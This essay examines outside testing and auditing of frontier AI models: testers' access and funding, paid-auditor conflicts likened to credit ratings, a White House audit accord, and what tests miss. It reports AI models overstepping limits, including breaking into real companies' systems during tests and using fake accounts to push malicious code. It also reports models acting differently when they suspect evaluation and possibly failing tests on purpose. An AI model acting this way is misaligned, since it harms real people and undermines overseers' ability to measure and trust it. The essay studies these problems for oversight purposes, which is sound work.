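Many claims are too vague to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators mostly measure what models do and seldom confirm specific claims, partly because companies have made few claims precise enough to confirm about, for example, how well their safeguards work. To check a statement like "our protections are robust", an evaluator must first persuade the developer to specify what evidence would show that it is false.

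### Who does the testing

Outside testers differ most in what they can see and who pays them:

| Tester | Access | Main funding | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly models anyone can use | Donations and commissioned work, including from OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| METR | Public models, and some unreleased models and internal records by agreement | Donations | METR, though developers can keep some evidence confidential |
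| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The institute, which is part of a government department |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Unreleased models by agreement, and any model it can download | Taxpayers | The government |
| Commercial auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company they examine | Often the company, through the contract |

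Epoch AI's results have both lowered and raised estimates of what OpenAI's models can do. Epoch AI scored o3 far below the FrontierMath figure OpenAI had announced, and later declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated after Astra's results. It can do much of this testing without special permission because anyone can pay to use a released model.

METR helped correct Anthropic's count of the cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic announced three incidents in July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to show METR, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident that month if it hadn't had to show its records to an outsider.

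METR also contributes to developers' own reports. According to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities.

Britain's AISI had confirmed Anthropic's main claim about Mythos Preview, that it was much better at hacking than earlier models. AISI's later tests of Mythos 5 revealed behaviour that the developer would have had little reason to advertise. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident in August.

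The institute was partly responsible for the incident because it had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does by default. Outside testers had made a similar mistake in Anthropic's four cases, which all happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Testing a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous, so testers need good security as well as well-designed tests.

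The institute's access also depends on the developer. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Anthropic did give the institute an early version of Mythos 5.2. A tester that a developer can skip might still be honest about the models it tests, but the public can't assume it tests every important one.

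American officials cannot require early access to models either. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that a June order lets developers give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but does not let the government approve or block a release. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump called off a signing event for an earlier version, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

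CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can test models that anyone can download without asking their developers for permission. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* challenged the Chinese developer's reputation for low prices, finding that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The measurements may well be right, but a US government agency has an interest in American models winning, so it would be valuable for testers in a third country to repeat them.

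Commercial auditors are the hardest to judge. Brundage and colleagues found little public information about particular audits, largely because contracts restrict what evaluators can disclose. An auditor may have corrected several developers' claims in private, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has already used the uncorrected figures.

All these organisations are small compared with the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI, and put METR's staff at 21 to 50. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and CAISI has far less.

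### When the tested firm pays

An auditor who needs a client's next contract has a reason to be lenient. The best-known example is credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Since the 1970s, the organisations selling the debt have usually paid for the rating, rather than the investors buying it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a few large banks regularly brought mortgage securities to the rating agencies, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could try another.

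The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment from issuers was one cause, but the agencies' models had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Auditors of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients. If an auditor passes half of all false claims to keep its clients, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 25% to only 39%. A non-profit that refuses payment still has part of this problem, because it needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can put evaluators under unspoken pressure to soften their conclusions.

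Several proposals aim to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor, and a separate body would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Payment for audits could also come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to estimate the risk accurately, but less reason to consider harms its policies exclude.

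Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about which works. The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

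*Frontier AI Auditing* also grades audits by how much they depend on trusting the company. At the first of its four levels, which it considers the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the fourth, they could rule out any important deception. Nobody can yet carry out the top two levels. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, so they could benefit if auditing became routine. The levels are still useful, because "independently audited" could otherwise describe very different audits.

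### The White House accord

Six companies will soon have to decide what kind of auditor they want. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
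- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems.

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, they also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and to aim for a board committee meeting, by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to use.

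Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the labs' promises to hire auditors are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in credit ratings. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the deal as "police yourselves".

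The audits could still be useful. An auditor might find that a company's monitoring missed half of its models' break-in attempts, which no benchmark would show. But the auditor's job is to examine safety controls, which excludes false claims about how well a model does accounting and nearly all the claims that regulators have punished so far. Forecasters would benefit more if the companies published the auditors' findings on capability, including any evidence that a model can do more than its developer reported.

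### What a good test can miss

A pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure. Solving 50 unfamiliar problems shows that software can solve problems of that kind, but a failure may only mean that it needed better instructions, more time or a missing tool. AISI's first hacking tests of Mythos Preview had this problem because they limited the amount of text.

If a tester's methods bring out a real ability only 60% of the time, a failed test lowers a forecaster's estimate that the ability exists from 25% to about 12%. With methods that bring it out 95% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2%. The weaker methods may be good enough when an investor is considering a start-up, since the firm can show the tester how to get better results. But a developer whose model has a dangerous ability may not want to help, so safety testers need time to improve their methods.

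Brundage and colleagues warn that test results can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change a model, its instructions or the software around it without having it retested. They suggest that each finding should be published with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Outsiders can already detect some changes by regularly sending a model the same questions and comparing its answers. If the invoice firm replaced version 3.2 with a cheaper model, its customers might notice this way that the old 95% figure no longer applied.

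The newest difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a task. At that rate, testers would need about 2,500 cases to find 100 in which the model showed no suspicion. Even those 100 might not be typical, since something about them made the model less suspicious.

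A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits, based on signals inside the model, of whether this awareness shaped one of the model's choices. By this measure, it did in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

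A model may be more honest than usual when it expects somebody to grade its honesty, but it may also attack more freely when it thinks its victims are imaginary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's hacking exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence that something is wrong with a model, even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

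Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. The second explanation would be much less reassuring, because a model might behave worse when it believed nobody was checking.

Tests of ability are less distorted when a model knows it is being tested. Knowing this doesn't let it solve a problem that is beyond it, so a pass still counts, but it could fail on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A tester can look for deliberate failure by giving a model the same kind of problem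 in an obvious exam and in what looks like ordinary work. If the model does much better in the work setting, the exam score understates its ability.
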